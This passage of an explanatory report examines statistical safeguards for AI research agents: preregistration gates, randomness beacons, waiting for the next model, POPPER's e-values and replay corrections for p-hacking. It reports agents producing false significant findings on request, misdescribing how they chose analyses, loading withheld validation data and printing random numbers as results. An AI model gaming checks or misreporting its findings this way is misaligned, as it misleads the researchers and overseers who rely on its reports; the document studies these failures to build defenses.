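The power check can reject good studies too. None of the benchmark's claims had an established effect size in the literature, so the check used the default of 0.3 standard deviations for all of them. A study with 60 people per group would fail, even if the researchers expected an effect of 0.8, which needs only about 25 per group. With a reference effect of 0.1, the share of supported claims that Full accepts falls from 41% to 14%.

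Wei and colleagues also ran CONFIRM on 289 plans it had written itself, mostly from questions proposed by GPT-5.5. Full confirmed 74 of them. The researchers then repeated all five checks on unused data for the claims where suitable data existed, which were 65 of the confirmed claims and 144 of the withheld ones.

| Result on unused data | Confirmed at first (65) | Withheld at first (144) |
|---|---|---|
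| Passed all five checks | 25% | 3% |
| Passed the replication check | 63% | 15% |

The gate clearly separated stronger claims from weaker ones. The 25% figure also overstates how many confirmed claims failed, because 22 of the 65 failed only the power check, which depends on sample size, not the result. Without it, 38 of the 65 would have passed. The 37% that failed to replicate is more worrying. Small samples may explain some of those failures, but an agent would take a considerable risk by treating "confirmed" claims as settled.

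This suggests that later evidence should be able to remove a "confirmed" label in a shared store. Repeats would need fresh data, though, and brain-scan datasets are scarce, so agents would soon reuse the same held-out data.

### Writing the checks for machine learning

Wei and colleagues suggest that other fields could write their own versions of the checks. CONFIRM requires a fixed plan, whereas POPPER lets an agent choose its tests as it goes. Much of what a plan for a machine learning experiment must fix is easy to list, and the programs already produce logs, but deciding what counts as a fair comparison is difficult.

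**Seeds and power.** A random seed sets the chance elements of a training run or evaluation. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports three runs of an unchanged agent on 51 tasks. Twenty of the tasks changed outcome between runs, even though the totals were 30, 30 and 31. With 33 tasks run once each, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 25 percentage points or more. Running each task three times lowered that minimum to 14 points.

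A gate should therefore measure the noise before it accepts any gain. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs an unchanged baseline on several seeds. It accepts an improvement only if the gain is at least twice the noise and the new version meets the safety constraints on every seed. In *PACE* (2026), agents without such a rule kept every change that looked like an improvement. They accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those were false improvements. With any of the statistical gates tested, agents accepted fewer than one change per run.

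**Search history.** Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks to find ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. They got it down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. If each run counted as a test, CONFIRM's rule would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.000005.

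Under the usual statistical approximation, the final comparison would need only about four times as many runs to keep its power, which is a small addition to a search of 10,000 runs. A gate could also freeze the final version and test it on seeds that the search never used. This would remove the advantage of lucky seeds, but not of lucky evaluation data.

**Implementations.** One idea can lead to many programs, and an agent may keep the one that happened to score best. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write fresh programs for ideas they had already selected. On 31 tasks, the selected programs scored about 0.4 points higher than the fresh ones. In one analysis, nearly all the difference came from a single task, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Still, a few fresh implementations would be a sensible counterpart to CONFIRM's 24 versions.

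**Baselines and tuning budgets.** Machine learning most needs a confound check here. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Many speedups that earlier papers reported over AdamW, the standard optimizer, came from tuning AdamW too little. With fair tuning, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW on the largest models tested.

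A plan would need to list, for each method, the settings to tune, the range of values and the number of tuning runs. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings for AdamW alone. Software could then check the logs to confirm that the methods had equal tuning budgets. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) includes a checklist that instructs agents to use the same seeds, data splits and compute for every method, but an instruction is weaker than a check on what the agent did.

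Equal budgets would not guarantee a fair comparison, since the ranges could suit one method better than the other. Poor tuning can also hide a real effect. Prime Intellect's agents did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, and the company suspects the agents dropped some good ideas as a result.

**Leakage.** Software can search for test items that also appear in the training data, and the store can keep the test labels on a machine the agent cannot reach. Reworded copies are harder to find, and so are test questions that a language model saw in its original training.

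Parameter Golf, a public contest to train the best small language model in ten minutes on eight processors, already combines several of these rules. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions, many of them made with coding agents. According to *record submissions*, a guide to the contest, a new record had to beat the old one by a minimum margin and show this at *p* < 0.01 over several runs. With the margin, a change that does nothing has much less than a 1% chance of passing. Anyone who changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, also had to prove that the score was still correct. But OpenAI did not automatically verify every entry, and a contest has an advantage over most research because rivals have already tuned the record that a newcomer must beat.

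Code can't easily decide whether an experiment measures what the claim is about. Language models can help, but they aren't reliable enough to decide. In Ebadian and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 chose the sound design over the flawed one 77.9% of the time, counting a choice as correct only if the model made it in both orders. When it scored each design separately, as a reviewer for a store would have to, it rated the sound one higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. About 14% of the pairs were probably ambiguous or wrong, so a perfect score was not possible. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of seven automated reviewers found only 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers.

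Machine learning makes it easier to test the gate. A store could rename the baseline, present it to an agent as a promising technique and request evidence that it works. If the renamed baseline reaches "established", that is a false positive. The store could run hundreds of these trials. Because the agent would be free to search for a way through the gate, the trials could expose flaws that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

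## Preregistration when data can be generated at will: waiting for the next model

A registry's timestamp shows when a plan was submitted, but not what its author had already seen. This matters little in a clinical trial, because the deaths or heart attacks to be counted have not happened yet. But an agent that studies language models can generate its data before it registers a plan. Suppose it runs 100 wordings of a useless prompt on the same questions, for a few cents each, and tests each wording at the 5% threshold. About five will pass by chance. The agent can then register one of the five, run it again on the same model and questions, and get nearly the same result. The finding is false, even though the plan predates the official run and the report matches the plan.

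Human researchers can also register whichever design they expect to succeed, but each trial run requires time and participants. CONFIRM prevents trial runs by freezing the plan before its program reads the outcome data. This works if the data are in a file that software can withhold, but not if the agent can generate more by calling a model or running a simulator.

### Thirty-one choices and a pilot history

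*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a preregistration template for studies that use language models as participants, for example in economic games. The position paper, written for the machine learning conference ICML, lists 31 choices that researchers could adjust after seeing results. Many have no counterpart in studies of people. They include the exact model version, the wording of the prompt, the temperature (how random the model's word choices are), the number of tokens it may use, and whether to retry or drop a question it refuses to answer.

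To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number seen just beforehand. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Results ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

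In the template, researchers specify the exact prompts, model versions, settings, exclusion rules and statistical test. If another model grades the answers, they must specify that model and its prompt too. Researchers who want to compare several models have to list them all beforehand and report every result. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work, and attest that they have not begun collecting data.

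Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages anyone from searching for a favorable result. Vaccaro is right about the need, but that doesn't make a timestamp more informative. Both fields about rehearsals depend on the author's word. An agent could also miscount by accident if it did its pilot runs in an earlier session that it can no longer read. The environment's log could supply the count instead, provided all of the agent's model calls pass through that environment.

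### A registry that agents must call first

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes earlier registration. AI scientists would have to register every hypothesis in a central, machine-readable repository before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. An agent's software can register a hypothesis with a single automatic request, so bypassing registration would be deliberate.

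Under this rule, pilot runs count as tests, and the repository would show all 100 prompts instead of only the one that worked. It would also show when agents in different laboratories test the same idea, which may happen often. When Bisht and colleagues asked models for new hypotheses based on materials science papers, ten hypotheses from ten models amounted to only 3.6 distinct ideas, and ten from one model amounted to 2.9.

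A small version of such a registry already works. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes an agent that gives each hypothesis a starting probability and attaches evidence that raises or lowers it. The registry keeps every entry, and allows the verdict "supported" only at 80% or above and "refuted" only at 20% or below. In one run on crystal structures, the agent registered 16 hypotheses and closed all of them, so the abandoned ideas stayed visible. But the agent judges its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started above 70% ended as "supported", which could mean that the agent had good judgement or that it tested those hypotheses too gently. It also runs experiments with its usual tools, so it could run one first and register the hypothesis afterwards.

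A compulsory registry therefore has to control the tests, for instance by issuing the key that starts each run. A single research system can arrange this, but it is much harder when an agent can run the tests privately beforehand through an ordinary account with a model provider. In that case, the confirmatory test has to include something the agent could not have seen, however many private runs it made.

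### Registering for a model that is not out yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) uses an unreleased model for this purpose. The protocol is for research that uses a language model to take measurements, such as labels for texts. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

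The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, because otherwise an author could dismiss an inconvenient model as unsuitable. Thomas and colleagues suggest criteria such as price, a minimum benchmark score and a maximum rate of unusable answers.

They tested the protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find, so any effect a researcher reported would be false:

- **Peer reviews.** Models labelled 100 reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the true share written by AI should be zero. A result counted as a hack if the model labelled at least 3% as AI.
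- **Food diaries.** Models read 100 pairs of consecutive daily food logs and judged which day had fewer calories. An imaginary researcher wants to show that a diet intervention between the two days worked, but there was no intervention. The second day was lower in 50% of the full set of 9,161 pairs and 49% of the sample. A result counted as a hack if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

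Each of the 20 models did both tasks in 11 configurations. Some configurations changed the prompt by adding worked examples, asking for evidence in favour of the desired answer or describing the intervention as promising. Others changed the randomness settings or presented ten items at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released the models between August 2025 and May 2026.

The *mitigation rate* is the share of hacks that the protocol would have blocked. A hack counts as blocked if the same configuration gives a result below the threshold on the next model.

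| Test | Hacks | Blocked on the next model | Mitigation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 | 74% |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 | 73% |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 86% |

Thomas and colleagues filed the plan for their preregistered test on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. The seven hacks came from GPT 5.4, which was new at the time and not on the plan's list of pilot models. This departure from the plan did not make the result look better, since the protocol would have blocked all five hacks from the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat.

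A strategic author could register the configuration with the highest score on the latest model, or the one that has hacked the most models so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more under both strategies. It was at least 50% among models from the same company, though these groups were small. The researchers also built real effects into the food diaries by resampling the pairs. The next model found these effects about as often as the original model did on resampled data, so the protocol doesn't seem to reduce statistical power.

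One weakness of waiting for the next model is that testers with early access and the developer's own agents can query it before its release. Their plans should name other companies' models.

### How much of the protection is chance

With 100 pairs of food logs, chance typically moves the result about five percentage points from 50%, and a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. The real models reached 53% in 44 of 184 usable cases, or 24%. Most of the diary hacks are therefore probably lucky results rather than prompts that reliably push a model towards the second day.

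If that is correct, a hack on one model should do little to predict the result on the next. We can test this with the published scores by comparing how often the next model crossed the threshold after a hack with how often it did after an ordinary result.

| Result on the previous model | Next model crossed the threshold, food diaries | Next model crossed the threshold, peer reviews |
|---|---|---|
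| Hack | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| No hack | 31 of 129 (24%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |

On the food diaries, the next model was almost as likely to cross the threshold after an ordinary result as after a hack, so the 73% mitigation rate mostly reflects how often any result falls below 53%. Two configurations show how much luck is involved. Both use the same prompt at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely word, and differ only in a setting that should hardly matter there. None of five hacks carried over to the next model in one configuration, while five of seven did in the other.

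The protocol still offers some protection, because a lucky result gives no advantage on a fresh measurement. But the protection is only as strong as the test. With a threshold of 53%, about a quarter of false claims would still pass. Thomas and colleagues point out that a standard 5% test on 100 items requires 59%, and they chose the lower threshold so that small shifts would count. Only two of the 184 diary results reached 59%, so the experiment provides little evidence about hacks that would pass an ordinary significance test. The dataset had more than enough pairs to make 53% significant, which takes about 750.

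A useful control would be to repeat each hack on the same model with 100 new pairs. If about three quarters of the hacks also failed on those pairs, researchers could test on new data instead of waiting for a new model.

New data would probably not be enough for the peer reviews, where every "AI" label is a mistake by the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, and it would probably make similar mistakes on other reviews. Hacks also carried over more than twice as often as ordinary results turned into hacks. The next models to give usable answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT 5.3 Chat, labelled none of the reviews as AI-written, so waiting for a new model would have exposed the error, though it would not expose a bias that several models share.

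Researchers still need to commit in advance when they use newer models. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could be hacked with at least one configuration. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) treats a wrong conclusion as feasible if even one reasonable configuration produces it, and an author free to try different configurations on a new model would often find one. All four hackable models crossed the threshold on the food diaries, where 11 tries would usually produce at least one such result by chance.

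The protocol also leaves the items unchanged, so changing the model can't correct an unlucky sample. If the second day had happened to be lower in 60 of the 100 sampled pairs, every accurate model would have produced the same false effect.

### New seeds and new test items

Other parts of an experiment, such as the random seeds in machine learning, can also be unknown when the author fixes the plan. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes *seed hacking*, choosing the few seeds on which a method happens to beat its baseline. A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule, can prevent this. The author specifies in the plan which future beacon number to use, and a fixed formula turns that number into seeds.

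Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, did this in a study of whether models that simulate Atari games respond to the player's actions. They registered their plan at 06:27:24 on 6 November 2026 and took their seeds from the beacon number due at 06:29:00. The data came from a game emulator, so new seeds produced new episodes of play. Integrity checks in the software stopped the run twice. Each time, Xu and colleagues published a note on the problem before restarting with the same seeds. A store should require this too, because otherwise an agent could declare an unfavourable run broken and draw new seeds.

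A beacon can also assign treatments. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) compared two ways of formatting a written theory for a language model to turn into code. Panossian sealed the plan, then used 16 random bits from a later beacon number to assign the formats within 16 matched pairs. Neither registered hypothesis met its criteria, and Panossian reported both failures.

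The seeds in *TypedCSIP* (2026) offer weaker protection. They came from the digital fingerprint of an earlier preregistration, so the researchers could not choose them freely and any reader can recompute them. But the fingerprint already existed when the researchers wrote the new plan, so they could in principle have tried the seeds first. Taking the seeds from a beacon would have removed that doubt and required only a short wait.

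Public randomness can also pick the test items. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), the holder of a private dataset commits to its contents, and public randomness then selects which items to reveal, so the holder can't swap the data or choose favourable examples. A shared store could keep a large hidden pool of questions and draw 500 of them after receiving a plan. The pool must be hidden because an agent that has tuned its prompt on a whole public benchmark has already fitted the quirks of its questions, and a random sample would contain many of the same quirks.

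| Unknown when the plan is fixed | What it removes | What can still mislead | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Lucky runs | Lucky test items, quirks of one model | Minutes |
| Test items from a hidden pool | Lucky test items | Quirks of one model | Minutes, once the pool exists |
| The next model | Quirks of one model | Lucky test items, biases that models share | About two weeks |

None of these methods stops an agent from filing many versions of a plan and reporting the one that passes. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a preregistration site, blocks near-duplicate plans. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also describes a feature that links similar plans filed within days of each other. A store needs both, especially where waits are short. An agent that registers again after every failure could try about two dozen times a year if it has to wait for a new model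 each time, but hundreds of times a day if it uses a beacon.

### When agents can afford to wait

A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next model (median 10.3 days). The longest gap was 49 days, over the winter. Narrower eligibility rules lengthen the wait. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came out almost two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so a plan restricted to OpenAI's leading models could have been delayed for most of the summer.

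Two weeks is long compared with the time most agents take to do research. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) reports 12 automated research runs in 62 hours, about five hours each, and the system in *ScientistTwo* (2026) completes a research cycle in two to three days. The wait matters less in a project like the one in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), which lasted about ten weeks, roughly 90% of it spent on training or queueing for processors. Two more weeks would have lengthened that project by a fifth.

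Waiting uses little compute. The agents in *Athanor* (2026) use no tokens while a job runs, and an agent with a registered plan can work on something else. But waiting delays work that depends on the result. If each of AgentRxiv's 40 papers had waited for a new model before the next could build on it, the series would have taken about 19 months instead of about 54 hours of computing. As with advance review, a store should make only the final claim wait. It could hold all the waiting plans in a queue and run them together when an eligible model appears. An agent about to start an expensive training run could check whether the claim it relies on is still in the queue.

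Many claims can be tested without waiting for a new model. For a claim about a training method, a rerun with new seeds and hidden test items takes minutes and addresses the main sources of luck. Waiting for the next model is most useful when a language model does the measuring, as with the peer reviews, and a quirk of that model could create the effect.

Waiting for the next model is the wrong way to test a claim about one particular model. A prompting technique may help GPT-4o mini but do nothing for a stronger successor. If such a claim passes on new questions but fails on the next model, the store should label it "established" for the original model only.

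## Testing without a fixed plan: POPPER and replaying the agent

A plan fixed in advance suits a single question but works less well when each test depends on the result of the last, as often happens in agents' research. Two newer methods let the agent choose its analyses as it goes and still limit false positives. POPPER restricts what the agent can see when it chooses each test. Replay lets the agent see everything, then measures how much the agent's choice depended on the results and corrects the p-value for that dependence.

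### POPPER: evidence that multiplies

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientific claims earn their standing by surviving attempts to refute them. A user enters a broad hypothesis, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune system protein. No single test can settle a claim like this, so a design agent derives something measurable from it. An execution agent then writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value. POPPER either stops or designs another test, up to a preset maximum. It tries to reject the *null hypothesis*, which here is the claim that ZAP70 does not regulate the production of interleukin-2.

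Ordinary p-values are unreliable under this procedure, because anyone who keeps testing until a p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the payout averages at most a dollar. This holds even if a gambler stakes each payout on the next bet, whichever bets they choose and whenever they stop, as long as they make each choice before seeing the outcome. E-values from successive tests can therefore be multiplied. Under a true null hypothesis, the product averages at most 1, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. For a 10% error rate, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 10, and for 5%, once it reaches 20.

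The conversion formula is *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published ZAP70 example is consistent with κ = ½, which gives *e* = 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 0.25 then leaves the product unchanged, while a smaller one raises it and a larger one lowers it.

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between ZAP70 and proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
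| 2 | Whether ZAP70 and the pathway's genes are active in the same tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Whether variants that affect ZAP70 also affect the pathway | no result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Whether rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The product passes 10 in the fourth round, and POPPER accepts the hypothesis. (The published total only works out if the missing result in round 3 counts as a p-value of 1, which halves the evidence.)

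This flexibility makes each test more demanding. A single preregistered test at the 10% level requires a p-value of at most 0.10, but POPPER can stop after one test only if the p-value is at most 0.0025. Two tests with p-values of 0.025 each would also just meet its threshold.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The error limit holds only if every test is relevant to the hypothesis. For example, if ZAP70 has no role in producing interleukin-2, the effect being tested for must be absent too. Otherwise the agent may find a real effect that isn't evidence for the claim. POPPER has a language model score each proposed test for relevance and discards those with low scores. When three of the researchers rated 90 proposals themselves, they passed 77%, while the model passed 85%.

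The agent must also choose each test before it sees the data for that test. POPPER's design agent sees only table and column names, short descriptions and the results of earlier rounds. But the execution agent inspects the data before picking a statistical method, which gives it some room to choose a favourable one. The theory also requires the agents' training to be independent of the data, which is as hard to guarantee for public genetic databases as it was for CONFIRM's brain scans.

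Finally, the decision to stop may depend only on the results so far, which software can easily enforce.

Withholding data works much better than telling an agent not to look at it. Sargsyan (2025) tested this in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* with a prompt that rewarded Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for accuracy on validation data and encouraged it to load any it could find. Every working program it produced loaded the validation file. When the operating system removed that file from the environment where the code ran, none of the programs could read it.

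### POPPER's error rates

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about immune genes. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship. They set the error limit at 10% and ran most tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 genes | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 genes |
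|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 64% | 58% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61% | 90% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74% | 80% |
| ReAct, a general-purpose agent | 7.8% | 0% | 38% | 1% |

Fisher's method is a standard way to combine independent p-values, but it does not account for an agent that stops when the evidence looks good. The general-purpose agent made few errors mainly because it rarely accepted any hypothesis.

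The results depended heavily on the language model. POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and 3% with OpenAI's o1. It combined the evidence with the same formula in both cases, so the difference must come from the tests that the models designed and ran. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause (36%) of the failures that Huang and colleagues analysed.

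Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, all with or working towards PhDs, also tried to validate interleukin-2 hypotheses. POPPER's power and error rate were close to theirs, and it finished 9.7 times faster while running 2.5 times as many tests. A comparison with only nine people could easily miss a sizeable difference in accuracy, but the difference in speed is clear.

### Criticism: valid tests and real experiments

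*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) makes the most direct criticism of POPPER. It supports trying to refute hypotheses but objects that POPPER has only reanalysed existing databases. It cites one of POPPER's own false positives, in which an agent found a significant link between genetic variants and a gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and wrongly took it as evidence of regulation. Tests on shuffled data can't measure how often this happens, because shuffling also removes the real but irrelevant relationships that mislead agents.

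Fa and Culjak also gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no relationship. Both agents had to make defensible choices, and both succeeded. The first got a p-value of 0.0006 and the second got 0.855. Fa and Culjak conclude that more analysis of the same data won't settle such a question, and that agents should design experiments whose outcome would depend on which explanation is right. POPPER could in principle use such experiments, and in machine learning they often take few resources to run.

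*Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces P-Bench, which gives agents a dataset and a question and checks whether they choose a method that produces a valid p-value. Current agents make subtle errors even when the task is well defined. One such error is running a t-test on cross-validation scores, which treats the scores as independent even though they come from overlapping portions of the same data. When Sargsyan used this test to compare equally good models, the result was significant 37% of the time instead of 5%. If an agent used it in POPPER, its e-values would average more than 1 under the null hypothesis, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

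### Replay: would the agent have chosen this analysis anyway?

Unlike a human researcher, an agent can forget its results and start again. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) uses this to correct a p-value after an agent has explored the data freely. The p-value needs no correction if the agent would have reported the same analysis whatever the result, but it overstates the evidence if the agent tends to report that analysis only when the result looks good.

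Suppose the agent reports a p-value of *u*. If there is no effect, that analysis would produce a p-value of *u* or lower with probability *u*. The correction has to find the same probability among only those datasets on which the agent selects the analysis. Bayes' rule gives it in two lines:

Pr(*p* ≤ *u*, given that the agent selects the analysis) = *u* × Pr(selects it, given *p* ≤ *u*) / Pr(selects it)

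= *u* × λ

The ratio λ (lambda) is how often the agent selects the analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the one reported, divided by how often the agent selects it overall. Suppose an agent reports *p* = 0.03. If it selects that analysis on 40% of datasets where the p-value is 0.03 or lower, but on only 20% of datasets overall, λ is 2. The corrected p-value is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

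To estimate λ, the researcher saves the code for the agent's chosen analysis and runs it on many random subsamples of the data. This sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported, and the rest. The researcher then resets the agent and runs it with the original prompt, once on each of some subsamples from both groups. After each run, the agent states which statistical model and null hypothesis it chose and compares them with the original ones.

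The two groups need different weights. In the example, only 3% of datasets are favourable when there is no effect, so an overall rate of 20% means the agent chose the analysis on about 19.4% of the others (0.03 × 40% + 0.97 × 19.4% = 20%).

### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes after six and 12 months. The prompt asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and for a discussion of how exploratory the finding was. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. The refusals seen in earlier p-hacking experiments did little to prevent these false positives.

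They measured the correction's effect on false positives only for GPT-6-Luna. With 640 replays for each dataset, the number of significant results fell from 97 of 99 to five. In a second test, they used data from three published economics studies but replaced the treatment with one that could have no effect. The number of significant results fell from 99 of 102 to six. Both results are close to the intended 5%, but with samples this small, the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

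The correction also makes real effects harder to find. In further simulations, the programme raised employment after 12 months.

| True rise in employment | Detected by a test of employment fixed in advance | Detected by the agent's chosen analysis on new data | Detected by replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

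The fixed test has an advantage because the outcome to examine is already known. But if new data are available, running the agent's chosen analysis on them also detects more real effects than replay, and takes one run instead of hundreds. Replay is more useful when nobody can collect the data again, as with past elections or an old survey.

### Two published datasets

Gunsilius and colleagues applied replay to the many-analyst question of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They gave GPT-6-Luna survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries and a request from a pro-immigration group to lead with the most compelling finding. The model ran the same regression on six welfare questions and chose the one with the "clearest negative estimate". In countries where the immigrant share was 10 percentage points higher, support for helping unemployed people was 4.6 points lower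 on a 100-point scale (*p* = 0.0123).

The replays suggest that the agent chose its analysis partly for its result, although it had described its other regressions as a check on breadth that did not determine its choice. It selected the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples but only 32 of 500 others, which gives a λ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.0299. The finding therefore remained significant after the correction.

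The other dataset comes from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. Asked for the most statistically compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had added about three full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant (*p* = 0.025). With a λ of 1.72, the corrected p-value was 0.043. Because λ is an estimate, Gunsilius and colleagues also calculated an upper limit for the corrected value, which was 0.052, so the result narrowly failed this stricter test.

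On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a λ of 1.00. It usually declined to lead with the most compelling result, and it chose the same analysis on about 90% of subsamples whether or not that analysis looked favourable. But it reported false findings in 74% of the job-support simulations. A store therefore has to estimate λ for each claim, rather than measure it once for each model and apply it to every submission.

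### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often correct for multiple testing without being asked. In the minimum-wage task, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied a standard correction that raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Replaying the agent instead raised the original p-value only to 0.053.

The agent's correction is too strict in one respect, because it doesn't account for how little the choice may have depended on the results. But it can also be too lenient, because it counts only the analyses the agent tried on this dataset. On other data the agent might have tried different analyses, any of which could have produced a false finding. When the agent was replayed on subsamples, the number of tests it reported ranged from 6 to 194. CONFIRM's correction within a claim relies partly on a similar count, which is another reason to fix the list of possible tests before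 the search begins.

In the simulations with no effects, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied some correction to all of their significant findings, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for nearly all of its own. But none of the agents returned the corrected p-value as its main result, so a store that read only the main p-value would have missed every correction.

### What replay requires

Replay corrects for the agent's choices but not the researcher's, so the researcher must choose the prompt without reference to the data. If a researcher dislikes the first answer, rewords the prompt and submits the second answer, replay cannot detect that selection. The same problem arises if an agent brings notes from an earlier session with the same data, because those notes act as part of the prompt. Many research agents keep such notes, so a store would have to check where they came from.

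The agent must also favour good results on small samples at least as strongly as on the full data. The mathematical guarantee applies in the limit where the data grow and each subsample's share of them shrinks to zero. In both applications, the subsamples contained more than a third of the countries or restaurants, so the corrected p-values are approximations. The agent must also choose the original analysis often enough for the method to measure how often it does so. In 19 of the 99 simulations without effects, the agent did not choose the original analysis in any of the 640 replays, and the method treated the finding as not significant.

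Replay also assumes that the code does what the agent reports and that the agent correctly recognises matching analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent". It would not hold for AgentRxiv's agents, some of which printed random numbers as results. A store can reduce the risk by inspecting and running the code itself, and by having a stronger model check the matches, as Gunsilius and colleagues did for the minimum-wage data. As with POPPER, the statistical test must also be valid.

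Cost is another limitation of replay. The experiments used 240 to 640 replays for each simulated dataset and 3,000 for the minimum-wage data. That many replays may be affordable for a single short analysis, but usually not for a long search. AgentRxiv's 40-paper search cost about $124, so replaying the whole search 240 times would cost about $30,000. Testing the final technique on new questions would be far cheaper. Replay also needs the original model, and outsiders may have no way to run it once its developer withdraws it.

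### An error limit for the whole store

Preregistration, POPPER and replay all limit the chance that a particular false claim passes, but the number of false claims a store accepts still grows with the number tested. If agents test 10,000 false hypotheses at the 5% level, about 500 will pass, even if every test has a perfect plan.

Dividing the threshold by the number of tests would solve this if the total were known, but submissions to the store keep arriving. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes the same difficulty in shared biomedical databases, where independent researchers test new ideas at different times. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) extends the setting to language-model agents that generate one hypothesis after another.

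The usual target here is the *false discovery rate*, the average share of accepted results that are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 45 of the 125 accepted results (36%) were false. *Online* control keeps this share below a chosen limit at every stage, even though the store must decide on each result as it arrives. Such methods treat the allowed error as a budget. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) applied this idea to public databases long before agents used them.

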